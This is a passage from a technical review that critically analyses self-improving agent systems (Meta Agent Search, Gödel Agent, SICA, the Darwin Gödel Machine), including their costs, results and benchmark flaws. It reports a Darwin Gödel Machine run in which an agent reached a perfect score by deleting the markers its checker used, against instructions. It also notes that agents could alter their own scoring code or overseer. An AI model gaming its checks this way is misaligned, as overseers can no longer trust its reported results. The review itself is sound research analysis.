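- *RA-MoWE* (2026) gave AFlow only five rounds and used the same model to design and run the agents, whereas AFlow's default has a longer search and a stronger designer.

El and colleagues' comparison avoids most of this problem, since all three versions use the same models, tasks and number of rounds. Before this criticism of the search method, Hu and colleagues had themselves called its design "relatively simple" in their original paper and suggested a better balance between trying new ideas and refining good ones.

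### The break-even point

A search costs money before the agent it finds is put to use. El and colleagues asked how many questions that agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, falls below that of a hand-designed agent.

Let C0 be the cost of the search, C1 the designed agent's cost per question and a1 its accuracy. Cb and ab are the cost per question and accuracy of the hand-designed baseline. After n questions, the designed agent has cost C0 + n × C1 in total and given n × a1 correct answers. The baseline pays Cb/ab for each correct answer, however many questions it answers. The two are equal when

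(C0 + n × C1) / (n × a1) = Cb / ab

which gives

n = C0 / (a1 × Cb/ab − C1)

Take some invented figures. A search costs $50 and finds an agent that costs $0.010 per question and gets 73% right. The baseline costs $0.012 and gets 65% right. Then

n = 50 / (0.73 × 0.012/0.65 − 0.010) ≈ 14,400

If both agents cost $0.012 per question, the break-even point rises to about 33,900 questions. If the designed agent costs $0.012 and the baseline $0.010, the denominator is negative and the search never pays for itself. In general, the designed agent can break even only if the ratio of its accuracy to the baseline's is larger than the ratio of their costs per question. Here the accuracy ratio is 0.73/0.65, or about 1.12, so the designed agent must cost less than about 12% more per question than the baseline.

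El and colleagues found that the seeds-only version broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, but did not break even at any scale on MGSM or GPQA. No other version, including the original method, which uses the full archive, broke even on any of the four benchmarks.

Running costs can cancel a large gain in accuracy. On MGSM, the seeds-only version raised accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, a ratio of 1.35, but never broke even, so its agents probably cost at least a third more per question than the best seed. The search does not favour cheaper agents, and the designed agents were more expensive to run than the seeds on average. Those from the full archive were the most expensive.

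The full archive also makes the search more expensive, because more designs go into the model's prompts. Over 30 rounds, the seeds-only version includes 7 designs per round, for a total of 210. With the full archive, the number per round grows from 7 to 36, for a total of 645.

Other groups' figures suggest that $50 is a realistic cost for a small search. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on a 20-round AFlow search. Searches on multi-step tasks can cost much more. Shang and colleagues' figures for cost per round and number of rounds imply that a search costs $189 to $469 with GPT-4o and $15 to $89 with GPT-3.5. They left search costs out of their main cost comparison because a user pays them only once and can reuse the modules.

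The formula treats a wrong answer as worthless but harmless. El and colleagues say that it best suits tasks with a reliable way to check answers, where a user can discard a wrong one and try again. In other tasks, mistakes may cost far more than model calls. If each wrong answer cost $1 to correct in the example that never broke even, the designed agent would save 8 cents per question in corrections and cost only 0.2 cents more to run, so the $50 search would pay for itself after about 640 questions. The calculation also counts the hand-designed agents as free, which is reasonable for published designs but not for one that a company pays an engineer to develop.

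A search can also pay off if it lets a cheap model replace an expensive one. Zhang and colleagues report that AFlow's designs let smaller models beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55% of its running cost. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with an AFlow design, compared with 93.9% for GPT-4o called directly and 91.6% for GPT-4o-mini with the best hand-designed scaffolds. The test set had about 131 problems, so the lead over GPT-4o is roughly one problem.

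## An agent that rewrites its own running code: Gödel Agent

Meta Agent Search could rewrite any agent except the one that designed the others. Gödel Agent, by contrast, is a single Python program in which a language model can rewrite both the function that solves the task and the functions that decide what to rewrite next. Yin and colleagues named it after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but unlike that machine, it makes changes without first proving that they help.

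*Gödel Agent* argues that adding a program to improve the meta agent does not solve the problem, because that program would itself stay fixed, and so would any program added to improve it. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a later self-modifying system, makes the same point about an infinite regress. A program that can edit all of its own code avoids the regress because it needs no designer above it.

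### Replacing code while it runs

Python keeps the functions of a running program in memory, where the program can look them up by name, read them and replace them. Programmers call such a replacement monkey patching. In this example, an agent starts by asking a model once and then switches to a vote:

```
def one_answer(question):
    return ask_model(question)

agent.solve = one_answer

def vote(question):
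    answers = [ask_model(question) for i in range(5)]
    return most_common(answers)

agent.solve = vote
```

Python looks up `agent.solve` each time the program calls it, so every call after the last line uses the vote. The program does not restart, and its source file does not change. Gödel Agent also reads its own code from memory. Yin and colleagues call this "self-awareness" and explain in a footnote that they don't mean it in a philosophical sense.

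When a Python program replaces a function that is already running, the current call finishes with the old code. This matters for the main function, which runs the improvement process. If that function were a `while` loop that repeatedly got a change from the model and applied it, Python would keep running the old loop even after the model rewrote it, and the new version would never start.

Gödel Agent's main function is therefore recursive. Each call handles one round and can start the next by calling the function again by name. Python then runs the newest version, while the older version waits in memory for it to finish. STOP instead uses a short fixed loop that calls a replaceable function. That design would have worked almost as well for Gödel Agent, but the agent could not have rewritten the loop.

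### One cycle of the four actions

In each round, the model receives the agent's code, its latest score and the goal, and chooses a sequence of actions. Four are essential:

- **Inspect** reads the agent's current code, including the code that runs the improvement process.
- **Interact** runs the current task-solving function on the validation set and returns the score.
- **Update** replaces any part of the code with a new version.
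- **Continue** calls the main function again to start another round.

The steps below describe one cycle. The first three follow an analysis that the model wrote while working on MGSM, a multilingual maths benchmark, and the rest follow the general procedure.

1. The model inspects `solver`, the function that answers the questions. It finds a single call to a language model, with a requirement that the answer be a whole number.
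2. The score on the validation set is 45%, and the feedback includes questions that `solver` got wrong.
3. Before acting, the model writes down what it thinks went wrong. It blames the whole-number rule, skipped steps in the reasoning and misread questions in other languages. It plans to add a second call that reviews the reasoning, translate every question into English, and put solved examples in the prompt.
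4. The model writes a new `solver`, and the program replaces the old one. The model could also rewrite the main function at this point.
5. The program scores the new `solver`. If the code crashes, the program abandons the remaining actions and passes the error message on to the next round.
6. The model chooses to continue, and the newest version of the main function takes over.

The feedback in step 2 is more detailed than in Meta Agent Search, where the designer model received each agent's score but not the questions the agent had failed.

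The published algorithm has no rule for accepting a change. The update action installs new code immediately, and the code is scored only if the model chooses a separate action to do so. If the score drops, the model also has to detect the drop and restore the earlier code, although Yin and colleagues describe the agent on the project's web page as keeping improvements and undoing changes that lower the score. Promptbreeder and STOP compared scores to decide which changes to keep.

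### Results with GPT-3.5

In the main experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the questions. To make the comparison with other methods fair, Yin and colleagues did not let the agent use the internet or switch to another model for answering. They took the four question-answering benchmarks and the sizes of the validation and test sets from Hu and colleagues' work on Meta Agent Search. Every run began with chain-of-thought prompting. DROP scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy in per cent.

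| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Vote | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.2 | 64.4 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| MGSM (maths) | 28.0 | 28.2 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.2 | 30.5 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent's only large lead over Meta Agent Search is 10.8 points on MGSM. Its leads on MMLU and GPQA are well within the margin of error. Its 1.5-point lead on DROP is also small compared with the variation between searches. When El and colleagues reran Meta Agent Search, it scored 7.5 points lower on DROP than in the original paper.

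Even Gödel Agent's lead on MGSM depends on which earlier result it is compared with. Hu and colleagues' search that started from an empty archive scored 67.5%, three points higher than Gödel Agent.

Only the last column contains new measurements. Yin and colleagues copied the other scores from Hu and colleagues' paper, so differences in prompts, answer formats or scoring code could account for part of the gap. This seems likely because the best MGSM program that Gödel Agent wrote uses the same voting method that scores 28.2% in the table. It asks GPT-3.5 for five answers to each question and returns the most common one.

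The program differs from a plain vote in its prompt, which gives the model the role of "math problem solver", requires a whole number and includes the line "Verify each step before finalizing the answer." Such instructions can help, but 36 points is a lot to gain from them. According to the analysis quoted in the worked cycle, a single call scored 45% on the validation set, far above the 28.0% for chain-of-thought in the table. If that call was the unmodified starting program, nearly half of the apparent improvement existed before the search began. Running chain-of-thought and the vote inside Gödel Agent's own framework would have shown how much of the improvement came from the search.

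The best programs for the other benchmarks are votes too:

- **DROP:** the program collects 15 answers, five from each of three roles. It also keeps elaborate counts of how the roles performed, but its last lines ignore them and return the most common answer.
- **MMLU:** the program puts example questions in front of a five-way vote. One is about a character in an Austin Powers film, and another consists of the placeholder text "Lorem Ipsum?" with A as the correct answer.
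- **GPQA:** Yin and colleagues describe the program as a highly diverse vote based on role prompts. The printed code has only one role, "science professor", and sets the temperature to 0. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the vote has little to decide.

Gödel Agent could have written any Python program, yet on all four benchmarks it settled on a method that researchers had published in 2022.

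### Six runs, one score

Yin and colleagues ran the whole process six times on each benchmark, but they don't say whether the table gives the average of the six runs or the best one. It probably gives the best, because an appendix prints one program per benchmark under the heading of the best policies found. As with Meta Agent Search, the margins of error do not cover differences between runs.

The choice could matter a lot. The highest of six independent results is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean. If the MGSM runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would be around 6 points above the average run, more than half of the lead over Meta Agent Search. If the run was chosen by its validation score, its test score would be a fair estimate for that one program but would still overstate what a user should expect from a single run.

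A single run is cheap, however. Yin and colleagues put the cost of 30 rounds at about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. They don't make clear whether the $15 covers one benchmark or all four, and six runs would cost six times as much.

The Gödel Agent paper credits the saving to feedback, which lets the agent change direction and converge faster. But Meta Agent Search also ran for 30 rounds, so the saving must come from cheaper rounds, at about 50 cents each instead of $10. A likely reason is that Gödel Agent tested simpler programs. A candidate that makes one request for five answers costs much less to score than one that makes dozens of separate calls. Most of Gödel Agent's $15 went on having the model reread the growing record of earlier rounds each time.

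### Switching to a stronger model

In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions, and the scores rose to 90.5 on DROP, 90.6% on MGSM, 87.9% on MMLU and 55.7% on GPQA. They attribute the rise mainly to the agent's "spontaneous requests" for help from more powerful models such as GPT-4o.

On MGSM, the stronger model accounts for nearly all of the gain. OpenAI measured 89.9% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt, and Gödel Agent's 90.6% has a margin of error of two points, so there is no sign that the rest of the scaffold helped. On DROP, OpenAI measured 83.7 for GPT-4o, so the scaffold may have helped there. But OpenAI's prompts and question sets differed from Gödel Agent's, and the unrestricted agent also had internet access.

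Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on what counts as the "self". The choice of model is a line in the scaffold's code, and the agent changed that line without changing any model's weights. The new version is also better for a user who wants correct answers.

On the other hand, GPT-4o was part of the system from the start, since it did the rewriting. The agent gave the questions to the stronger of its two models, which an engineer could do by editing one model name. The agent's instructions also encouraged it to seek outside help through model calls, so its requests were not entirely spontaneous. An agent that already uses the strongest model available cannot repeat this gain. Switching to the stronger model also makes every answer more expensive, a cost the utility function does not include.

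The unrestricted scores are therefore evidence that the agent can find and use a better resource, but not that it can design a better scaffold. Comparing them with the GPT-3.5 scores in the same table mostly compares two models.

### How often a run went wrong

Yin and colleagues also ran the restricted version 100 times on MGSM and counted three kinds of trouble:

- 4% of runs ended unexpectedly, usually because the agent had broken the code that ran its own improvement process.
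- 92% had a temporary drop in score.
- 14% finished with a lower score than they began with.

The second figure is less alarming than it looks because, as with Promptbreeder's scores, retesting an unchanged program would give a lower result nearly half the time. A run with many rounds would therefore almost certainly include a drop. The paper does not report the size of the drops, which would show how many were real declines rather than noise.

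The 14% is more serious because an agent that always went back to its best version could finish below its starting score only through chance in the scoring. Some of these runs probably finished lower because the model failed to undo a harmful change, which is the risk of letting it choose which changes to keep.

Programs printed from the middle of the MGSM search show how badly it could go wrong. The version from round 6 matches keywords instead of using a language model. It extracts the numbers from a question and adds them if the text contains "sum" or "total", subtracts or multiplies them if it finds other keywords, and answers 0 if it finds none. Most MGSM questions are not in English, so it would rarely find a keyword, let alone choose the right operation.

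By round 20, the program was calling GPT-3.5 again, but only once per question and with a muddled prompt. None of the prompt's three "examples" contains a problem to solve. One consists of the label "Fraction and Cascade Operations", some vague advice and a number. A comment in the code contains the meaningless phrase "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

The agent's recovery from such mistakes depends on tools that its designers supplied. Yin and colleagues removed each of the four extra tools in turn and measured the score on MGSM:

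| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Gödel Agent | 64.2 |
| Without the tool for calling a language model | 60.4 |
| Without the tool for running code | 57.1 |
| Without thinking before acting | 50.8 |
| Without error handling | 49.4 |

The first two removals lowered the score less, which the paper attributes to the agent's ability to write replacements for those tools. Each of the other two removals lowered the score below Meta Agent Search's 53.4%. The agent's advantage on MGSM therefore depended on analysis before acting and on error handling, both designed by people.

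These figures carry the same uncertainty as the main result. If 64.2% is the best of six runs and each of the other scores comes from a single run, all four drops look larger than they are.

### The Game of 24

The Game of 24 is a hard case for the idea of an improving agent. A player receives four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

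The agent began with a prompt that asked GPT-4 to solve the puzzle step by step. In one run, after six failed attempts to improve this method, it deleted the call to the model and wrote an ordinary search program. The program picks two of the numbers, combines them and puts the result back with the others. It repeats this until one number is left, and tries every possibility until that number is 24. There are 12 ordered pairs and four operations at the first step, then six pairs, then two:

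(12 × 4) × (6 × 4) × (2 × 4) = 9,216

A computer can check that many sequences in a fraction of a second. Yin and colleagues report 100% accuracy for this version. The printed code finds the right steps but lists them one after another, as in "(10 - 4) (13 - 9) (4 * 6) 24", instead of building a single expression from the four numbers. So the 100% must come from a checker that accepted such a list, or from a slightly different program.

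This is the best change Gödel Agent made in any experiment, as measured by the utility function. It is also sensible engineering, because exhaustive search is faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model on this task. But the resulting `solver` can only play this game, and it is no longer a scaffold because it doesn't direct a model. The idea probably came from GPT-4o's training data, as solvers for number puzzles are a common programming exercise. Replacing the model with code failed on MGSM, where Gödel Agent tried a keyword program in round 6. The benefit of removing the model depends on whether the task has a simple exact method.

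Other runs kept the language model and improved how the agent used it. In one, adding code to check the model's answers raised accuracy by more than 10%, and retrying with information from earlier attempts added more than 15%. The agent also changed its improvement process by collecting more detailed error reports, improving its logs, removing redundant code and adding the ability to work on several changes in parallel. On the project's web page, Yin and colleagues put the overall improvement on the game at 4% to 78%.

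Yin and colleagues also compared four starting points: Tree of Thoughts, chain-of-thought, a basic prompt and a prompt designed to produce answers in the wrong format. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several partial solutions, judge them and continue from the promising ones. Better starting points led to faster but smaller gains, and none of the weaker ones overtook the results from Tree of Thoughts. They conclude that, with the models of the time, the agent had difficulty going beyond the best existing methods.

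This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a run that reached 100% from a chain-of-thought prompt. Both can be true if the comparison did not include that run, or if the Tree of Thoughts run also reached 100%. If the comparison did not include it, success depended on whether the model happened to give up on prompting, which it did in only some runs. Either way, the agent was applying known methods, so the search program does not contradict the broader claim that the agent struggled to invent new ones.

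### The claim to have no human-designed limits

In the published version of their paper, Yin and colleagues call Gödel Agent "the first fully self-referential agent framework". There is a strong case that STOP was self-referential a year earlier, since it ran an improver on its own source code and could change its learning rule from round to round. Any case for the word "fully" depends on Gödel Agent being able to rewrite more than STOP could, including the function that runs the rounds, the error handling and the list of available actions.

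Yin and colleagues also claim in their preprint that Gödel Agent is the first self-improving agent whose utility function "is autonomously determined by LLMs". Their algorithm contradicts this, since it takes the utility function as an input, and in the experiments the score was accuracy or F1 on questions with known answers. The corresponding passage in the published version calls Gödel Agent the first self-referential agent based on a language model and leaves out the utility function.

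Both versions state that the design removes human-designed constraints. Four human choices remain, although the agent can modify one of them.

GPT-4o did all the rewriting in the main experiments, so the quality of every change depended on it. Its weights never changed. Akbar, Qu and colleagues later tested Gödel Agent with smaller, cheaper models, Qwen and Claude Haiku, in *From Frontier to Frugal*. Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026) adapted the design for small models in *Polaris*. As future work, Yin and colleagues suggest letting the agent fine-tune its own model, which would change its weights.

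The goal prompt, which stays the same in every round, describes the agent's purpose, its tools and how it should work. It also recommends techniques to explore, including debate between models, role assignment and "step-back" prompting (asking for general principles before details), all of which were among the hand-designed baselines. The prompt tells the agent not to change any function's interface, meaning what the function takes in and returns. This stops one change from breaking other parts of the program, but it also rules out redesigns that need different inputs or outputs.

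Gödel Agent can change how it pursues a higher score but not what the score measures. A fixed score keeps results from different rounds comparable. Keeping it fixed takes some care, because the agent can inspect the variables of its environment as well as its own. If the scoring code or the correct answers were in the same running program, the agent might be able to read or alter them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a later system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which responds to existing self-improving agents' reliance on a fixed evaluator by letting the evaluator evolve together with the agent.

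The agent may rewrite its starting tools, so they are not fixed in the same sense, but the ablations show how much it relied on the versions it was given. Yin and colleagues propose that people design better improvement modules for future versions, because the agent was not yet stable enough and its errors could accumulate. They did not compare it with the most complex agents, such as the software development agent OpenDevin, because people had put extensive engineering into those systems, whereas Gödel Agent has to write all its code for a task itself.

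## Coding agents that edit their own repository: SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Gödel Agent was scored on reading, science and maths questions, but it had to write code to change itself, so it could get better at answering the questions without getting better at modifying itself. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) are coding agents meant to remove this mismatch. Their main benchmark, SWE-bench, tests them on editing other people's repositories (the folders that hold a software project's files), and they improve themselves by editing their own.

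### One score for two skills

If both jobs are coding, one score might measure both. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent is a repository of code, so improving it is a coding task.
2. An agent that scores higher on a coding benchmark is better at coding.
3. An agent that is better at coding makes better changes to itself.

If all three are true, a search that selects agents by benchmark score also selects better self-improvers, and the gains could compound. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) give this hope as a motivation for SICA in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Zhang and colleagues call the link between score and self-improvement a "key assumption" of the DGM.

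The first premise leaves out part of the job. A SWE-bench task starts with a written report of what is wrong, whereas a self-improving agent must first decide what to change. Choosing a useful redesign is a different skill from fixing a known bug. Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get SICA to propose changes that were new, feasible and interesting. The DGM leaves this decision to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which studies a failed task and proposes a change for the agent to implement. The agent then has an ordinary coding task, but becoming better at coding does not improve o1's choice of what to change.

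The second premise fails when a score rises for some other reason, such as luck, a faster tool under a tight time limit or a flaw in the scoring. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a scoring flaw. Their model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result, so in a separate experiment they used the DGM to search for agents that prevented this. The scoring code detected fake calls using markers that the agent's program recorded whenever it used a real tool. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score without stopping the fake calls, because it had removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone.

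The objection to the third premise is that the benchmark may measure the wrong coding skills. SWE-bench checks a repair by running existing tests. No such test shows whether a new feature will make an agent more capable, which becomes clear only after the new agent has attempted dozens of tasks. Later researchers tested directly whether an agent's score predicts the quality of its descendants.

### SICA's starting agent

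SICA's first version could open, close and overwrite files, run commands, use a calculator and summarise the results of earlier versions. A main agent divided each task among three sub-agents, for coding, general problem-solving and reasoning. Each sub-agent was a separate series of model calls that returned only its result, so the details of its work didn't fill up the main agent's prompt. The reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, and the others used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

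One self-modification can take about an hour, long enough for an agent to get stuck or drift from the task. SICA therefore has an overseer, a model that runs alongside the agent and checks a record of its actions every 30 seconds by default. The overseer can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, stop it. The overseer's code is part of the repository, so SICA can rewrite that too.

### How SICA chooses the next editor

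Each iteration has three steps:

1. The program runs the newest version on the benchmarks and stores its results in the archive.
2. It finds the version with the highest utility so far.
3. That version studies the archive, chooses an improvement and adds it to its own code, which produces the next version.

A failed version stays in the archive as an example of what to avoid, but the next edit starts from the best version. A bad rewrite therefore wastes only one iteration, whereas in STOP it could damage every later one.

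The utility combines accuracy, cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Costs above $10 per problem count as $10. After 300 seconds the program stops the agent and halves U, so the agent still gets some credit for work already done.

With these weights, ten percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.05, the same as saving $2 or one minute per problem. An agent that gives up immediately can score higher than one that solves a problem slowly. A wrong answer that takes no time and costs nothing scores 0.5, while a correct solution that costs $2 but hits the time limit scores (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35.

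### SICA's results

Robeyns and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks and 50 competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They added two benchmarks of their own, which test whether the agent can reproduce an edit from a real project's history and whether it can find where a project defines a particular name, such as a function name.

The run lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. The table shows selected versions, with accuracy in per cent and the average cost and time per problem.

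| Version | File editing | Finding definitions | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 82 | 35 | 17 | 65 | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 8 | 93 | 33 | 27 | 64 | $2.03 | 129 s |
| 9 | 88 | 40 | 47 | 61 | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 13 | 86 | 40 | 27 | 61 | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 67 | $2.20 | 117 s |
| 15 | 91 | 40 | 51 | 71 | $1.70 | 115 s |

The first version of SICA had to write out a whole file to change one line, which was slow and expensive. It soon built tools that change only part of a file. In iteration 9 it added a tool that analyses Python code to find where a name is defined, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47%.

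The published result is a rise from 17% to 53%. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so some of the movement between neighbouring versions is noise. The overall rise is too large to be noise, and the last version's score of 51% is further evidence that it is real. But 53% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 16 scores on the same 50 tasks that the search used to choose its editors. Scoring each of 50 tasks once as pass or fail would give only even percentages, so the odd ones may reflect repeated runs, partial credit or omitted tasks.

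Version 14 probably did not have the highest score under SICA's own utility function. If the four benchmarks count equally and the timeout penalty is ignored, its utility is about 0.66, lower than that of versions 10, 12 and 15, because it costs more per problem.

The low starting score also makes the gain look larger. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably held the first version back, and that much of the early improvement came from faster editing, which usually affects SWE-bench scores less. OpenHands, a hand-built coding agent, scored 53.0% on the full benchmark with the same Claude model. SICA therefore roughly matched existing hand-built agents, though on different tasks and under a stricter time limit.

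Early ideas also strongly influenced later ones in SICA's search, so a run that started with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often continued with variations on it. The agent had access to the whole archive, but every edit started from the current best version.

### Where SICA gained little

SICA's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 65% to 71%, a gain of three problems out of 50, which could easily be luck. In a separate run, Robeyns and colleagues tried SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, but it improved little on either.

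The starting agent averaged 76% across AIME and GPQA Diamond. By itself, o3-mini scores 87% and 79% on them at its highest reasoning setting, an average of 83%. In many runs the main agent passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent, so the scaffold could add little. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of SICA's additions, which were meant to encourage careful reasoning, interrupted the reasoning o3-mini had learned in training.

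### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts with a simpler agent that has only two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. For SWE-bench, it uses the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model as SICA, both to solve tasks and to edit its own code. An iteration goes as follows:

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive.
2. The o1 model receives the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted fix, and the benchmark's official tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
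3. The parent carries out the request in its own repository, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on ten tasks. A child that can still edit code goes on to 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The program adds the child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a repository, even if it scores lower than its parent.

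o1 sees the official tests, so it could pass on hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised solutions. The instructions also call for improvements that would work in any repository.

### Choosing parents from the whole archive

SICA always edits its best version. The DGM can branch from any version that has not reached a perfect score, but it prefers high scorers with few children. A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

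w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is its accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises steeply around 50% accuracy, and the second shrinks with each working child.

Suppose agent A scores 50% and has four working children, while agents B and C score 40% and 20% and have none. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.047. The program is therefore nearly three times as likely to choose B as A, and almost half as likely to choose C as A.

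A version that scores badly may contain a feature that becomes useful later, and the archive lets the search return to it. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that always edited the highest scorer could not have produced this lineage.

The DGM can change the agent, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. These rules are also code, so an agent could in principle rewrite them, but Zhang and colleagues expected that searching over them as well could take exponentially more computing power.

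### The DGM's results

After 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

As in SICA, several of the changes improved file handling. The agent could now view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also retried when its fix was empty or changed only test files. After a later change, the agent made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

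OpenHands scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model, so the agent produced by the search did about as well as a hand-built one. Zhang and colleagues point out that building such agents by hand also takes a great deal of engineers' time. But OpenHands was already open source, so a user who wanted only a good agent didn't need a $22,000 search.

In the second benchmark, Polyglot, the agent writes solutions in six programming languages, usually in a single file. Here Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents, and the cheaper o3-mini solved the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. The winning agent probably scored lower on the full benchmark mostly because it was selected for its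 score on those 50 tasks. If it again solved 19 of them, it solved only about 29% of the rest.

The Polyglot result also bears on whether coding scores measure skill at self-modification. When Zhang and colleagues ran the final Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini, it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent. The improved scaffold helped o3-mini a great deal but barely helped Claude, the model that did the self-modification. On Polyglot, at least, a large gain in score came with little sign that Claude coded better.

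Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than from Polyglot to SWE-bench. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also outscored the starting agent on that benchmark when run with two other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

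### Removing self-improvement or the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions of the DGM. In the first, as in Meta Agent Search, the starting agent does all the editing, so the editor never improves. The second has no archive and always edits the latest working version. The third, which they call DGM Greedy, always edits the highest-scoring agent, as SICA does. The Polyglot figures below are for the 50 tasks that the search used.

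| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |

When the agent making the edits never improved, the search still produced 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 points of its 24-point gain on Polyglot. Self-improvement accounts for the remaining 11 and 10 points.

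The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it also lacks selection by score. It accepts every new agent that can still edit code, so it cannot undo a harmful change. Its failure shows that the search needs some form of selection. The greedy version is a fairer test of the DGM's approach because it selects by score but never builds on weaker agents. It finished about 10 points below the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 below on Polyglot.

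A gap of 8 to 10 points on 50 tasks is only four or five tasks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary equally little between runs, luck is unlikely to explain the gaps on Polyglot. The comparison on SWE-bench, where a run costs thousands of dollars, has no repeated runs to support it.

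The versions also differed in cost, although they ran for the same number of iterations. On SWE-bench, the full DGM cost about $22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor and without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Part of the difference probably comes from step 4, which spends more on testing agents that do well. With another $12,000 each, the cheaper versions could have run longer and might have closed some of the performance gap, although the fixed-editor version's gains had already slowed.

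A more direct measure of editing is the share of new agents that could still edit code. It was 51.3% in the full DGM (about 41 of 80) and 32.5% (26 of 80) when the starting agent did all the editing. The improved agents thus seem to have produced broken agents less often. A single better editing tool could explain this. The starting agent has to rewrite a whole file for every change and can easily damage the rest of it, and a better tool would fix that problem once, without any compounding.

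### The diagnosis of STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA

Zhang and colleagues argue that STOP's meta-utility and Gödel Agent's tasks don't always reward the abilities that self-improvement requires. They also argue that STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA can get stuck because they lack open-ended exploration, a search that also develops agents with no immediate advantage.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments mainly test the second criticism. The greedy run suggests that always editing the best version works less well within the DGM. This run does not reproduce SICA, which chooses its own improvements and has sub-agents, an overseer and a score that includes time and cost. The experiments did not include STOP or Gödel Agent.

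None of the runs tests the claim that a coding score guides self-improvement better than the scores the earlier systems used. Testing it would require running two searches that differ only in whether they select agents by coding or by, say, maths questions, then comparing how well the resulting agents modify code. The fixed-editor run shows that agents selected for coding were better editors than the starting agent. This fits the claim, but the run did not compare them with agents selected by a different score.

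### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Both systems relied on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI created in 2024, to decide which changes were improvements. Zhang and colleagues chose it because they believed all its tasks were solvable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many are unsolvable or nearly so. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

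The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details missing from the task description. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use the same name. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the agent was not told to add.

Faulty tests can't easily explain a rise of 30 points or more, because each version of an agent was scored on the same tests. They do lower the highest score an agent could realistically reach. They may also have misdirected the DGM's search, which bases its proposals on failed tasks. When a faulty test rejects a correct solution, the DGM prompts o1 to find a weakness in the agent that produced it.

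Contamination is harder to assess. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for certain tasks, so their training data must have included some of the benchmark. All four tasks OpenAI uses to illustrate contamination are among the DGM's 200. The audit did not cover the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zhang and colleagues thought models' training data probably included SWE-bench, and added Polyglot partly for this reason.

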